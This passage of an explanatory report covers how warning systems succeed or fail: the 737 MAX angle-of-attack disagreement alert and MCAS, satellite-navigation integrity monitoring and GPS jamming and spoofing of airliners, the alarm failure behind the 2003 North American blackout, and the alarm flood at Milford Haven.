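| January to April 2015 | Collins delivers software in which the alert works without the dial |
| May 2015 | Boeing reports that the alert can appear together with a flag meaning that one side has no valid reading |
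| July 2015 | Collins makes the software check for the dial before showing the alert, and Boeing tests and accepts the change |
| August 2017 | Boeing discovers that the alert works only on aircraft with the dial, three months after the MAX entered service |
| November 2017 | Boeing confirms that it will leave the repair until 2020 |
| After the Lion Air crash | Boeing informs the FAA, and on 6 November 2018 issues a bulletin to airlines |

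The July 2015 change was meant to suppress the disagreement message when one vane had no valid reading, because the message would then be meaningless. But the new check required the dial to be on the display, and most aircraft had no dial. Boeing's test confirmed that the change had fixed the original problem, but apparently nobody noticed that it had also disabled the alert on those aircraft. The A330's 60-knot rule had silenced a true stall warning in a similar way.

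After Boeing found the defect, it concluded in an internal review that the defect did not affect safety. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the delay. In October 2017, another employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and in August 2018 it produced a manual for Lion Air that still described a working alert. By the time of the crash, the defect affected more than 80% of the fleet, or about 200 aircraft. The bulletin issued after the crash listed the alert as a sign of false data only if the aircraft had the optional dial.

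### What the crews faced

The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics replaced the aircraft's left vane with one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the left stick shaker vibrated throughout, and messages warned that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain did so, restored the power, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. The captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches.

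The next crew had the same false reading on flight 610. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved for ten seconds, and they countered it with the switches on the control wheel. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, so the crew had no reason to know that keeping the flaps extended would stop it.

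On flight 302, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, about 59 degrees above the right vane's. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a revised procedure for this fault, which required pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second automatic movement and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief nose-up adjustments by electric motor, which suggests that the power was back on. Five seconds later, the stabiliser moved again by itself and the aircraft pitched down.

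### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB found that this rating depended on the assumption that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it with normal use of the controls and immediately relieve the force on the column. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they had memorised for it. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

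Boeing had checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that would cause it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. They didn't get the stick shaker or the messages that speeds and altitudes disagreed, which a false vane reading also causes. All the signs in the test therefore suggested a stabiliser problem, while most of the early signs on the real flights suggested a problem with airspeed or altitude, or a stall.

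The NTSB concluded that Boeing's hazard assessment did not adequately consider how multiple simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The crews of the two accident flights and the Denpasar flight responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The board compared the alerts with the failure messages on flight 447. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure could produce. It also recommended that the agency develop standards for tools that show pilots which action to take first.

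Boeing also had evidence that pilots could react slowly even without the extra alerts. In 2012 simulator tests, one of its pilots reacted to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, but another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the risk of a slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The simulator tests took place during a demanding turn and before Boeing increased MCAS's power, so they did not reproduce the accidents. Still, the captain of flight 302 first used his trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move.

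### What each repair would have done alone

Boeing's new software compares the two vanes and prevents MCAS from acting when they disagree. In AIN's *Boeing Details 737 Max Updates* (2019), Boeing also said that pilots could always counteract the revised MCAS by pulling back on the column, and that it knew of no failure that would make MCAS act repeatedly. Boeing separately restored the alert on every MAX so that crews would know when the vanes disagree.

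The Denpasar flight suggests what the logic repair alone would have achieved. After the captain cut the power, MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, and the crew reached Jakarta even though the stick shaker and false readings continued. The new logic would have blocked MCAS from the start, without anyone having to diagnose the fault, so it would probably have prevented both crashes. However, one successful flight with a third pilot helping is limited evidence. Both crews would still have had conflicting speeds and an unexplained stall warning, and the pilots of flight 447 lost control of a flyable aircraft in that situation.

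Restoring the alert alone would not have stopped MCAS from acting on the false reading. On both accident flights, the vanes disagreed before the flaps came up, so the alert could probably have appeared before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. A crew that knew about MCAS could then have kept the flaps extended or cut power to the stabiliser motor early. The Lion Air crew didn't know about MCAS, and for them the alert might have been just one more message among many. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently found the right switches without the alert, which would not have reduced the force they needed to hold the nose up.

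The alert might have helped mechanics more than pilots, because mechanics would have had hours to respond to it and the pilots of flight 610 had only minutes. If "AOA DISAGREE" had appeared on the earlier flight to Jakarta, the captain could have reported it, and mechanics would have had a reason to test the vane that had just been replaced. The committee considered this the most important of at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor before flight 610.

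Switching MCAS off when the vanes disagree also has a drawback, because the aircraft loses the function even though one vane may be working. The loss matters little in ordinary flight because, as Boeing's *737 Updates* explains, MCAS is meant for unusual conditions such as very slow flight or aggressive manoeuvres.

### Was the alert necessary for safe flight?

Boeing argued that the alert was not necessary for safety. Its *737 MAX Software Updates* describes the alert as additional context for understanding why the two pilots' speeds and altitudes differ, and says that no pilot action in flight requires knowing the angle of attack. In February 2019, an FAA review board also found that the lack of the alert was not an unsafe condition. The House Committee, though very critical of Boeing, did not challenge that judgment. The FAA's acting head added that once the alert was part of the approved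 design, it had to work on every aircraft, whether or not it was necessary for safety.

The pilots had to oversee MCAS as well as fly the aircraft. MCAS acted on the angle-of-attack reading, so they could not judge whether its actions made sense without knowing whether that reading was reliable. Boeing's argument is reasonable if the pilots' only job is to fly the aircraft, since they can do that using pitch, thrust and a reliable airspeed, and the alert did not call for any specific action. But the lack of a specific action could equally be a reason to write a better procedure. Boeing told the committee that the alert would help crews understand the effects of a failed sensor.

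The argument is also flawed because a broken alert, unlike no alert, can falsely reassure pilots. According to the manual, a message would appear if the vanes disagreed, so a pilot who saw no message had reason to think that they agreed. Boeing knew that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, but Indonesia's investigators noted that crews would not have known this.

### The enhanced system and the last MAX models

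As with the Toyota pedal, comparing two sensors does not show which one is wrong. Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system therefore also checks whether each vane behaves as expected. Boeing describes five software monitors based on how a vane should move in different situations. The vane should briefly turn to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, and the vane should read near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. The Lion Air vane, which had a constant error of about 21 degrees, should have failed the second test. After a bird strike, a vane may jump to a very high value and lose the current that heats it.

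When a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. The pilots' displays also show "AOA FAIL" and which vane failed, left or right, so the crew no longer has to work through a long checklist to find out. If the monitors miss a false reading, pilots can turn off the stick shaker with a new switch. This could help them concentrate, but they could also silence a genuine warning, as the crew of the A320 at Perth might have done.

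Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s, and reported that the monitors would have caught every vane failure the search found. This suggests that the monitors rarely miss known kinds of failure, but it does not show how often they would reject a healthy vane. Such errors matter more in this design because the same test controls both the system's logic and the signal to the pilots, so a mistake would deprive other systems of good data as well as cause a false alarm.

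Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* reports that EASA required the system as part of its agreement to let the MAX fly again. But Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* says that EASA did not consider the system necessary for a safe return to service. The regulator therefore let airlines resume flights without it.

The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and crew alerts. It certified the MAX 10, which introduces the enhanced system, on 20 October, completing the MAX family, according to Boeing (2026).

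Under a 2022 US law, the MAX 10's approval also set deadlines for the rest of the fleet. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that new MAX aircraft must have the enhanced system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings within one year of that approval, and existing aircraft within three. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives the dates as October 2027 and October 2029. Boeing must pay for the upgrades, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. Until an older MAX gets them, its pilots have the repaired MCAS and a working disagreement alert, but must still work out for themselves which vane is wrong.

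## How satellite navigation receivers state how wrong their position may be

Aircraft receivers for GPS and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) can calculate both a position and a bound that the position error should almost never exceed. The disagreement alert on the 737 MAX, by contrast, doesn't show pilots how far off either vane may be. Pilots using GNSS get a warning when the bound is too large for the approach. The guarantee covers failures that designers planned for, such as a satellite with a faulty clock, but it is much weaker against the false signals that aircraft now meet near war zones.

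### A bound on the error

A textbook chapter, *Advanced RAIM*, sets out the terms in which engineers state the guarantee:

- Protection level: a bound on the position error, which the receiver calculates from the satellites' positions in the sky and the expected errors in their signals.
- Alert limit: the largest error that is acceptable for the operation.
- Time to alert: the longest acceptable delay before a warning.
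- Integrity risk: the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time.

LPV-200, a type of satellite-guided approach, can bring an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot has to see the runway. Its alert limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, and its time to alert is 6 seconds. The integrity risk must be below 2 in 10 million per approach.

A receiver cannot measure its own error, because it would need to know the true position. Instead, it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the satellites in view are bunched in one part of the sky, small errors in distance can produce a large error in height, so the protection level rises. These invented figures show what can happen on an LPV-200 approach:

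| Actual vertical error | Vertical protection level | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20 m | No | Normal approach |
| 3 m | 50 m | Yes | The position is good, but the receiver cannot guarantee it |
| 45 m | 50 m | Yes | The pilot learns in time not to rely on the position |
| 45 m | 20 m | No | The pilot trusts a dangerous position |

The warning means that the error could exceed 35 metres, not that it does, so the second row is not a false alarm. The receiver cannot distinguish the second row from the third, so the pilot should stop relying on the satellite guidance in both.

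Needless warnings still cause problems, so the standard also limits interruptions: the service may fail, from any cause, in no more than 8 of every million 15-second periods. Under a separate accuracy requirement, 95% of vertical errors must be below 4 metres. The protection level is therefore a poor guide to the likely error, which is usually far smaller.

### Checking the satellites against one another

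The bound is valid only if something detects faulty satellites. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the receiver detects them itself by comparing the satellites' signals. According to the *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report*, people in aviation have known about the method since the late 1980s, but the original version supports only lateral navigation. Engineers are developing an advanced form of RAIM to meet the LPV-200 requirements, which were first written for systems that also use monitoring stations on the ground.

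The basic test has five steps:

1. The receiver times the signal from each satellite to measure its distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so it has four unknowns to solve for: three coordinates and the clock error.
2. If it has more than four measurements, it finds the position and clock error that fit them best. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared mismatches and gives more weight to the more precise measurements.
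3. It subtracts the distance expected at the fitted position from each measured distance. The differences are the residuals.
4. It combines the residuals into one number, the test statistic. Borre (2009), in *GPS Easy Suite II*, uses the weighted sum of their squares.
5. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the receiver declares a fault.

In matrix form, the measurements are y = Gx + n, where x holds the four unknowns, G describes the satellite geometry and n is the error. The least-squares solution is x̂ = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀWy, where W holds the weights, and the test statistic is (y − Gx̂)ᵀW(y − Gx̂).

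A receiver using one constellation needs four satellites for a position, five to detect a single faulty satellite and six to exclude it, as *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* notes. Four measurements always fit four unknowns exactly, even if one measurement is badly wrong. A fifth can reveal a conflict, but the receiver cannot tell which measurement is bad, because dropping any one leaves four that fit exactly. With six, the receiver can drop each satellite in turn, and the remaining five agree only when the faulty one is dropped.

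The same reasoning is easier to follow with a single unknown. Suppose four instruments measure the same distance, each with a normal error of about 1 metre, and read 100, 101, 99 and 130 metres. The least-squares fit is their average, 107.5 metres, which gives residuals of −7.5, −6.5, −8.5 and 22.5. Their squares add up to 677. With normal errors alone, the sum would exceed 16.3 only once in 1,000 tests, so there is clearly a fault. To find its source, the receiver can leave out each reading in turn and test the other three, for which the threshold at the same false-alarm rate is 13.8.

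| Reading left out | Average of the rest | Sum of squared residuals | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 110.0 m | 602 | No |
| 101 m | 109.7 m | 621 | No |
| 99 m | 110.3 m | 581 | No |
| 130 m | 100.0 m | 2 | Yes |

The remaining readings agree only when the fourth is left out. Advanced RAIM uses a related test, which compares the position calculated from all the satellites with the position calculated without a suspect satellite. In this example, the two positions differ by 7.5 metres when the bad reading is left out, and by less than 3 metres when any other reading is left out.

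Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faults go undetected. The protection level has to allow for undetected faults, because a fault just below the threshold still shifts the position without triggering a warning.

### Errors that all the measurements share

Now suppose the true distance is still 100 metres, but something adds 30 metres to every reading. The instruments read 130, 131, 129 and 130 metres. Their average is 130 and the squared residuals add up to 2, so the test passes even though the answer is 30 metres wrong. More instruments with the same error would not help.

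In a real receiver, an equal shift in every distance would have little effect on the position, because the fit would absorb it into the clock error. Errors are dangerous when they match the changes in distance that a different position would produce. If the errors equal G times a displacement d, the fitted position moves by exactly d and the residuals do not change.

Satellites can produce such errors without any attacker. *Advanced RAIM* calls faults that affect several satellites of one constellation together "wide faults", and reports two in Russia's GLONASS. Corrupted data about the Earth's orientation, which all satellites in a constellation use, could cause another. A receiver can check one constellation against a second, independent one, and the designers of advanced RAIM consider wide faults in both at once unlikely enough to ignore.

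A cross-check therefore detects only disagreement between its sources, so it misses any error they all share, as when ice blocked several of the Pitot probes on Air France 447. The figure of 2 in 10 million also depends on assumptions about how often satellites fail and whether they fail together, much as statistical guarantees for medical AI depend on assumptions about the patients. An attacker can break those assumptions by transmitting false signals that imitate many satellites at once.

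### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, while spoofing replaces them with fake signals that make receivers calculate a false position or time. Military forces use both against drones and missiles. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic services, dates a significant rise in incidents to August 2023. It describes airlines as bystanders, affected mainly because they fly over or near conflict zones.

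A jammed receiver loses the satellite signals and its stated uncertainty grows, while a spoofed receiver may report a precise position that is wrong. EASA therefore has to look for the two attacks in different ways when it maps interference. Aircraft broadcast an integrity rating from 0, for an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, for 7.5 metres or less. EASA suspects jamming where the ratings of several aircraft in one area drop below about 7 after a long spell of good signals. For spoofing, it looks for an aircraft whose reported positions would require an impossible speed. On 25 November 2026, its list of the main areas affected in the previous week had 43 regions of airspace, with Ankara's at the top.

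GPS losses in airlines' recorded flight data rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Murphy (2026), a Boeing engineer, presented a much higher figure in *GNSS RFI* at a workshop of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Monitors on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s recorded GPS trouble on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, or about 30%, between June 2024 and May 2025. The count includes false positions and dates as well as lost signals, but lost signals alone affected about 21% of flights. Much of the difference between the two sources probably comes from the routes that these long-haul aircraft fly.

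Of the affected flights in Murphy's data, 72% lost GPS, 19% had position errors and 9% had wrong dates or times. Most recovered before landing, but about one in eight of those with position errors did not. IATA found that recovery can take more than half an hour in a significant number of cases, so a receiver may still report a false position after the aircraft has left the affected area and begun its approach.

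EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin revised in July, says crews have no specific alert that distinguishes jamming from spoofing. EASA considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may take longer to notice it. Murphy warns that spoofing can produce misleading guidance with no warning. Some aircraft systems compare GPS with other sensors, but Boeing designed those checks for signal failures, and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing.

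The crew of an Airbus A319 approaching Bacău in Romania on 2 December 2025 received conflicting information about how reliable the aircraft's position data was. According to the preliminary notice, BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, messages reporting faults in both GPS receivers appeared several times, yet the navigation system rated its accuracy as "HIGH" when the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles to the right of the radio beam leading to the runway. As the crew tried to regain the approach path, a terrain warning sounded. They climbed and asked controllers for headings. The local newspaper Deșteptarea reported that they landed about 25 minutes later.

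Jamming can protect aircraft from spoofing if having no position is safer than having a false one. *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) describes this practice at the US Army's White Sands Missile Range. Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the laboratory who has taken part in tests there, says that some of the tests use spoofed signals. The Army placed powerful jammers around the range so that civilian aircraft would not follow the false signals.

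But a crew still has to manage without GPS. On 14 May 2026, a medical flight crashed into a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing four people. Military jamming had disrupted the plane's GPS, and pilots had received advance notice of the jamming, according to *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026). *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, reports that controllers had asked the military to stop. The controllers then advised that the jamming could resume because the aircraft was on a visual approach. Investigators have published only a preliminary report, so how far the jamming contributed to the crash is not yet known.

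### False warnings of mountains

Terrain warning systems are meant to stop crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Their look-ahead function compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map and sounds a "pull up" warning if high ground lies ahead. If GPS supplies a false position, the system checks the wrong part of the map. If the altitude is false, the system can place the aircraft below mountains that are far beneath it. Dawn quotes Thierry Oriol, a Boeing 777 pilot, describing a departure from Beirut on which the aircraft's systems placed it at the level of the Alps. IATA also lists missing terrain warnings among the possible effects of false GPS data.

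Some crews have ignored the warnings. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) reports that an American Airlines 777 received a "pull up" alert at 32,000 feet over Pakistan in March 2024, and that its captain knew the alert was false. A long-haul pilot for a British airline described a similar incident in an article on Magzter. The instruments showed an altitude of about 500 metres when the aircraft should have been at 11,500, and the pilot took no action when the terrain alarm sounded, despite years of training to pull back on the controls.

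In 2024, EASA reported that other crews had obeyed false warnings and climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers. Such a climb can take an aircraft through the path of others above it. EASA's 2026 bulletin adds that "pull up" alerts take priority over traffic alerts, so a false one may displace a true warning about a nearby aircraft.

The FAA describes the pilot's choice as ignoring the alert or flying the mandatory escape manoeuvre, while an audible warning sounds that the crew cannot mute or turn down. At 32,000 feet the choice is fairly easy, because no mountain is that high and the barometric altimeter does not need GPS. It is much harder during a night descent among mountains. In 2024, a working group on spoofing convened by OPSGROUP, an organisation of pilots and flight operators, called the number of false alerts "astounding" and warned of an "increasing normalization of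 risk". It also found that the terrain system may not work properly even after GPS returns. A crew that has learned to disregard the alarm at cruising height may then hear it near the ground, where it could be false or real.

### Ways to detect a false position

A check for spoofing has to use evidence that the false signals have not affected. The simplest check is whether the readings are physically plausible. EASA's symptoms of spoofing include sudden changes of time and an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed. In its bulletin, EASA tells crews to compare satellite time with another clock and to watch the estimated position uncertainty. These checks can miss spoofing, because a false position that drifts slowly may not produce a jump, and the A319 at Bacău still had a "HIGH" accuracy rating when it was miles off course.

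Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations and rotations, so false radio signals cannot affect it directly. But its errors grow with time, and many aircraft use GPS to correct them. A spoofed GPS signal can then corrupt the inertial position, which could otherwise reveal the spoofing. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) therefore advises crews to switch off the mode that combines GPS and inertial data on aircraft that have one.

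Crews can also check their position against ground beacons, which EASA asks national authorities to keep available. These beacons can fail too. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* describes a flight to Réunion in August 2026 that encountered GPS jamming over the Red Sea and later received unreliable distances from ground beacons during its descent. The crew landed safely by sight, and the investigation is still open. IATA recommends checking the position with air traffic control before troubleshooting. But controllers need radar for this check, because some of their displays use the position the aircraft broadcasts, which may come from the spoofed receiver.

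New receivers could reject more false signals. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, offers authentication that lets a receiver verify who issued the navigation data. This defeats simple counterfeits, but a transmitter that rebroadcasts genuine signals could pass the authentication along with them. Engineers are also working on antennas that suppress signals from an attacker's direction. Murphy says that protecting integrity while such an antenna is active is a major problem. The first certifiable standard for receivers that use two frequencies and several constellations should appear in early 2027. It will require these receivers to recover after they leave the area of interference, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

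For aircraft already in service, the plan relies mainly on procedures for the next three years, because no quick technical fix would suit every type. It proposes studying portable spoofing detectors and showing interference on pilots' tablets. EASA's bulletin supports the tablet maps but notes that they show recent rather than current interference.

Guidance on terrain warnings is still developing. OPSGROUP's report suggests turning off the look-ahead function at cruising altitude, but only where the airline has an approved procedure. This prevents false alarms where mountains pose no danger, but the crew must remember to turn the function back on before descending. The European plan calls for airlines and controllers to agree on common procedures for false terrain alerts. EASA's July bulletin gives pilots a phrase, "GNSS PULL UP", to tell controllers that they are climbing because of a terrain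 alert linked to interference. Controllers can then warn nearby aircraft, even if the crew does not yet know whether the alert is false.

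## Missing alarms in the 2003 blackout and too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in northern Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility where it started, had stopped working almost two hours earlier without the operators realising. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales had the opposite problem in 1994, when 275 alarms went off in the eleven minutes before an explosion.

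### An alarm system that stopped silently

Grid operators cannot watch every line and power station at once, so they depend on alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two kinds. A status alarm goes off when a device changes state, for example when a breaker opens and disconnects a line. A limit alarm goes off when a measurement, such as a voltage, leaves its permitted range.

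FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The company's analysis suggests that the alarm software then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data accumulated until it overflowed the software's buffers. At 14:41 the server running the software failed and a backup took over automatically. The backup received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and diagnostics showed that every expected process was running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were working again.

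The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid data and sending it to neighbouring control centres. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the displays for open breakers. This would have been slow, because with both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed within 3 seconds could take up to 59. Many of the paper charts in the control room also depended on the failed servers. Their pens kept drawing a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this.

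| Time | Event | Who had evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | Apparently nobody |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP, the neighbouring utility, which phones FirstEnergy |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | Main and backup servers fail | FirstEnergy's computer staff |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | MISO, the regional coordinator, whose operators miss the alarm |
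| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips | A tree-trimming crew, and MISO through an overload alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line trips for good | AEP, which phones again |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator reports that the computers are not updating | FirstEnergy's computer staff and one operator |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line trips and the blackout starts to spread | Control centres across the region |

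The first three lines to fail permanently had touched overgrown trees. One of them, Harding–Chamberlin, was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so an overload alarm could not have predicted its loss, but a status alarm would have reported it immediately.

### Why the operators discounted telephone calls

When AEP first called about the Star–South Canton line, FirstEnergy's operators replied that they had seen nothing at their end. They discussed the call among themselves at 14:51 but dropped the matter because they had no evidence of their own. AEP called again at 15:19, this time with confirmation from the site that its equipment had operated. The FirstEnergy operator answered that without any trouble or alarms, there was no problem.

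The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, which is reasonable only while the alarms work. Nothing in the control room showed that the alarms had stopped working. A minute after the second call, even AEP decided to treat the readings from its own equipment as a "fluke". FirstEnergy's initial doubts were therefore understandable, although an operator could have settled the question by looking up the status of the breakers.

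The doubts became harder to justify as more calls came in. At about 15:35, two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre reported disturbances. The operators began to suspect something was wrong, but one thought it must be "somebody else's problem" because "I'm not showing anything". At 15:46 the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time and warned that its reactor unit was close to disconnecting from the grid. Ten minutes later PJM, another regional coordinator, reported an overload on a FirstEnergy line, but the operators still thought AEP must have lost major equipment.

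Some of the calls were also misleading. The tree-trimming crew named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing through the line it had named. When MISO called at 15:36 to warn about what would happen if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, it did not know that the line had failed four minutes earlier.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the most important reason for the delay was that the operators rarely shared what they heard. One worked across the hall from the others, and they kept separate handwritten logs. One log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. They found no indication that the operator mentioned the loss to colleagues.

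The computer staff heard at 15:42 that the alarms had failed. Repairing them required a complete restart, which would have left the operators with even less information while it ran. They decided against it because the grid was by then already precarious.

Working alarms could have given the operators about an hour to act. The investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout. The operators had the authority to do this, but they had no simulator training for emergencies, and FirstEnergy did not routinely study the effects of losing another line. AEP and PJM could see the overloads but found no practical way to relieve them.

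NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids, and its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) does not count the alarm failure as a cause. It attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. That is fair, but the design of the alarm system was also a decision. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, though not in this way, and the company had no system to warn operators when it failed.

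### The regional grid model

MISO might have noticed the problems that FirstEnergy missed. Every five minutes, a program called a state estimator normally combined measurements from across the region into one consistent picture of the grid. A second program used that picture to test whether losing any single line or power station would overload something else.

The state estimator needs correct data on which lines are in service. If its model shows a disconnected line as carrying power, no solution will fit the measurements well, and the mismatch reveals an error, much as large residuals do in a satellite receiver. At about 12:15 the mismatch went outside acceptable bounds. An analyst traced it to an out-of-service line whose status was not sent to the model automatically. By 13:07 both programs had produced good results. But the analyst had switched off the five-minute trigger while looking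 for the fault, and went to lunch without switching it back on.

More than an hour and a half passed before anyone noticed. By then the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped, and its status did not reach the model either. An engineer identified the line as the likely problem at 15:09, but a MISO operator wrongly said it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption, until MISO phoned PJM, which was responsible for the line. The model found a solution at 15:41 and returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

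Unlike FirstEnergy's alarm software, the model signaled a problem. Its mismatch showed that the measurements and assumptions conflicted, but not which assumption the analyst should correct. The forgotten trigger was a simpler failure because it left no result to check. If both programs had been running, MISO could have learned after 15:05 that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would cause an overload, up to 26 minutes before the line was lost.

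MISO received a signal when the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, but its display showed the signal as a change in a breaker, and operators had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. MISO discovered the loss of the line that evening, when staff reviewed the log.

### Showing that the warning channel works

An alarm panel looks the same when the alarm software has failed as when the grid is healthy. In a common design for telling the two apart, the alarm program sends a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds to a separate timer, called a watchdog. If the messages stop, the watchdog alerts the operator.

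NERC's *TOP-010-1* now requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm processor fails, and NERC requires the same of regional coordinators. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples, and says that a stall in the alarm processor must not also stop the monitor. The drafters dropped the word "independent", so the monitor can be part of the same computer system as the alarm processor, as long as the two do not fail together. FirstEnergy's backup server, which took over the stalled program, would not have met that condition.

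The heartbeat also has to come from the part of the program that processes alarms. If it comes from another part, the watchdog will report that the system is working even when alarm processing is stuck, as the diagnostics did at 15:08. A stronger test would send a dummy fault through the whole chain at regular intervals and check that an alarm appears on the operator's screen.

If every value on a screen had its age beside it, an operator could distinguish a steady voltage from one that had stopped updating. NERC has a less strict requirement, that grid operators have criteria for judging the quality of their data, such as a maximum time between updates, and show staff the result, for example with colours or flags. A flag is easier to notice than an age among thousands of values, but it works only if someone has chosen a sensible time limit. Transmission operators must also show staff the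 quality of the analyses they use to assess the grid, including state estimates. Such a display might have shown staff at MISO that the last good solution was an hour old.

### A flood of alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven. Over the next few hours, the plant kept pumping flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet was closed. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and escaped from a broken pipe. The resulting explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

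According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, there were 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or about one every two and a half seconds. Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on them. HSE found that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective.

The operators at Milford Haven would have had no time to read the 275 alarms even if all of them had been true, so this problem was different from the cry-wolf effect of false alarms. A single fault can set off many true alarms. If a pump stops, for instance, the flow through its pipe falls, then the pressure, and then the level in the next tank, and each may have its own alarm. The crew of Air France 447 had a smaller version of this problem.

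Even with fewer alarms, the valve indication would still have been false, and the operators would have needed to compare it with other measurements to notice. HSE found that the control panel's graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. A screen showing the flows into and out of the vessel side by side could have exposed the contradiction, because a vessel with an open outlet should not keep filling.

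HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Because of those attempts, it is uncertain how much difference better displays alone would have made.

### Rules for managing alarms

After Milford Haven, engineers began to design alarm systems around the limits of the operator's attention. The most influential guide, EEMUA 191, first appeared in Britain in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 followed.

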